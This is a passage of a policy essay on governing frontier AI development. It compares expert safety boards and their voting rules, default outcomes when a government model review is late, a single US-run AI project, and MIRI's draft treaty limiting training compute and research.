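Most of the boards Schuett and colleagues studied had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can take more cases and be more varied, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily but is affected more by a single conflict of interest. Senior members find it easier to get information and influence decisions, which matters most if the board can only advise. A board with legal power needs prestige less, so it can choose members for what they know. Schuett and colleagues note that junior people often do the actual work.

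Choosing members for their knowledge is also difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse advises against assuming that someone who has published machine-learning papers can judge catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas in the study of such risk. Familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how the experts saw the risks, so whoever decides which expertise counts may also decide how cautious the board will be.

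Schuett and colleagues warn that a board will tend towards inaction if a decision needs too many votes or too many members present. If a developer needs the board's approval, deadlock stops the project, but if the developer may go ahead unless the board objects, deadlock lets it through. Boards with the same members and voting rule can therefore wrongly block projects under the first arrangement and wrongly allow them under the second.

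A board without binding power has few ways to influence a company. At Axon, which makes tasers, nine of the 11 members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A mass resignation gets attention, but it also removes most of the board.

### What happens when the review is late

OpenAI's framework of June 2026 would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend changes but could not block a model. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

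Khan objects that this design gives permission by default when the evaluators are overloaded. A developer would still have to publish the findings and could be liable for severe harm, which Khan thinks is enough for most risks. It is not enough for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit cannot undo one. Khan also sees a benefit in having no single government censor between a company and its customers. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a very different system, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

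The proposals differ mainly in what they would do while the answer is still missing:

| Proposal | Situation | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Evaluators miss the deadline | Developer may release |
| Khan's alternative | Evaluators miss the deadline | Extension for a limited time |
| ARI, disputed safeguard | Nobody has settled whether it is adequate | Work or release stops until someone does |
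| ARI, emergency order | Government does not go to court within 72 hours | Order lapses |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Board has not approved the next step by a supermajority | Project waits |

Khan's extension is a sensible compromise, but it only postpones the question, because the evaluators may still not have finished when the extra time runs out. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies about $100 million a year for the center, but Khan thinks the main shortage would be of experts, whom AI companies can pay more.

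The default when a review is late should probably depend on whether the decision can be reversed. A developer can usually withdraw a small update to a model already in use, so a late review could reasonably mean permission to proceed. The weights of an open model can't be recalled once released, so the developer should wait for the review. If permission were automatic in dangerous cases, there would be no minimum requirement whenever the evaluators were busy. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar distinction in voting, with simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible.

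### A single project with no rivals

Most of these designs assume several developers with different methods. Hastings-Woodhouse considers what to do if the US government brought general AI development into one project under its control, as a congressional commission suggested in 2024, but takes no position on whether that would be wise.

Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse both the training of a large model with more computing power than before and the use of a model inside the project for specified kinds of research. One precedent Hastings-Woodhouse uses is the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities. It has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas the AI board's decisions would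 bind the project. The AI board would rule on technical safety and leave questions of strategy, such as how to negotiate with China, to others.

A single project can set one threshold for stopping and keep to it without fearing that a less careful American rival will overtake it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people and finally from the board.

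Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to safety its own team, to replace the variety that competing companies provide. This is a partial substitute at best, because the teams would share a budget, a leadership and probably the same underlying models, and so would make some of the same mistakes. They could also merge if one approach looked especially promising, and at that point the scientists in Zollman's models sometimes settled on the worse method. The reserve that Wu and O'Connor suggest for less popular approaches would help here too.

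Setting a minimum is also not fully separate from choosing a method. Hastings-Woodhouse lists the board, along with the safety teams and the project's leaders, among the bodies that would decide which safety approaches to pursue. A board that helped choose a method would later have to judge safety cases based on it. There might also be too few outside experts, because the project could have hired most of the people who understand frontier models.

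### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's institute. The treaty is meant to be uniform, because one country that kept working toward superintelligence could defeat the whole agreement.

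The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its executive council, which other countries could join later. Countries would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban on large runs prescribes no method, but the list is a uniform rule that limits every run in the middle range to the same set of techniques.

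The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. The restrictions cover work that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect, such as better ways to train general systems and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. A division with a representative from each member country would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research. It could move the boundary as AI changed.

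This is close to the sorting that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed, and it has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues fear advances like the transformer, which was equal to about two years of ordinary progress, but the division would probably have classed the transformer as harmless work on translation. The rules on research also require experts who can judge a design, which a limit on computing power alone would not.

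Enforcing those rules would be hard too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support or check compliance, including advance registration and review of plans for controlled research, but leaves open which research to restrict. About half of the new techniques behind two well-known models needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop, too few for anyone to find reliably. Scher still expects the law to deter most people, and guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

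Scher and colleagues warn that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions with little or no benefit, and their treaty takes some account of this risk. The head of its technical body could immediately tighten some limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The members would also hold a review conference every three years.

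The treaty itself would have no end date, however, and every council member would have to agree to any amendment. With two members, either could keep a needless restriction in place or block a necessary one. Scher and colleagues consider it a strength that the limits would be hard to weaken. That makes sense if a wrong approval could be fatal, but useful research could also stay illegal for decades because one government found the ban convenient.

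Scher and colleagues leave open the conditions for lifting the halt. Possible conditions include a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The last condition would bring back the problem of a project without rivals. The first two may be hard to meet during a halt, because researchers could not test their methods on the more capable systems that the treaty forbids. The technical body could allow exceptions for safety evaluations, but Scher and colleagues do not explain how far these could go.

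### Whether a minimum needs a theory of safety

Nuclear regulators can require a reactor design to keep the expected rate of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate that rate for a new design because they know how pumps, pipes and fuel fail. A board could set the same limit for AI, but nobody could calculate the rate for the most serious risks. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself, although OpenAI's framework would require companies to evaluate both.

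For many risks, a board can set a minimum without a theory. It can require that outside biologists try and fail to get a model's help with a virus, that a model run on an isolated computer, or that a company have an emergency plan. These minimums rest on tests and ordinary engineering, and they are also the ones that a developer can meet in several ways.

Another option is to limit something measurable that roughly tracks the danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they limit computing power instead because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. A limit on computing power goes out of date quickly. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, a training run of 10^24 operations five years from now would produce a system that takes about 2.4 × 10^26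 today, more than twice the threshold in the bill that California's governor vetoed. The board would have to keep lowering the limit, and deciding how far would require some idea of which abilities are dangerous.

A board could also place the burden of proof entirely on the developer and refuse any system without a convincing safety case. This rule doesn't prescribe a method or a theory, but the members still need some theory to decide what is convincing. If they all hold the same one, only projects that fit it will pass. Otherwise, the result will depend on who happens to be on the board.

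Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. This is consistent with a rule that sets only a minimum, since a project that cannot meet the minimum has to wait. But such a rule gives developers no choice of method if no method is good enough. Until researchers know what evidence would show that a far more capable system is safe, a board would have to either refuse every such system or guess which ones are safe.
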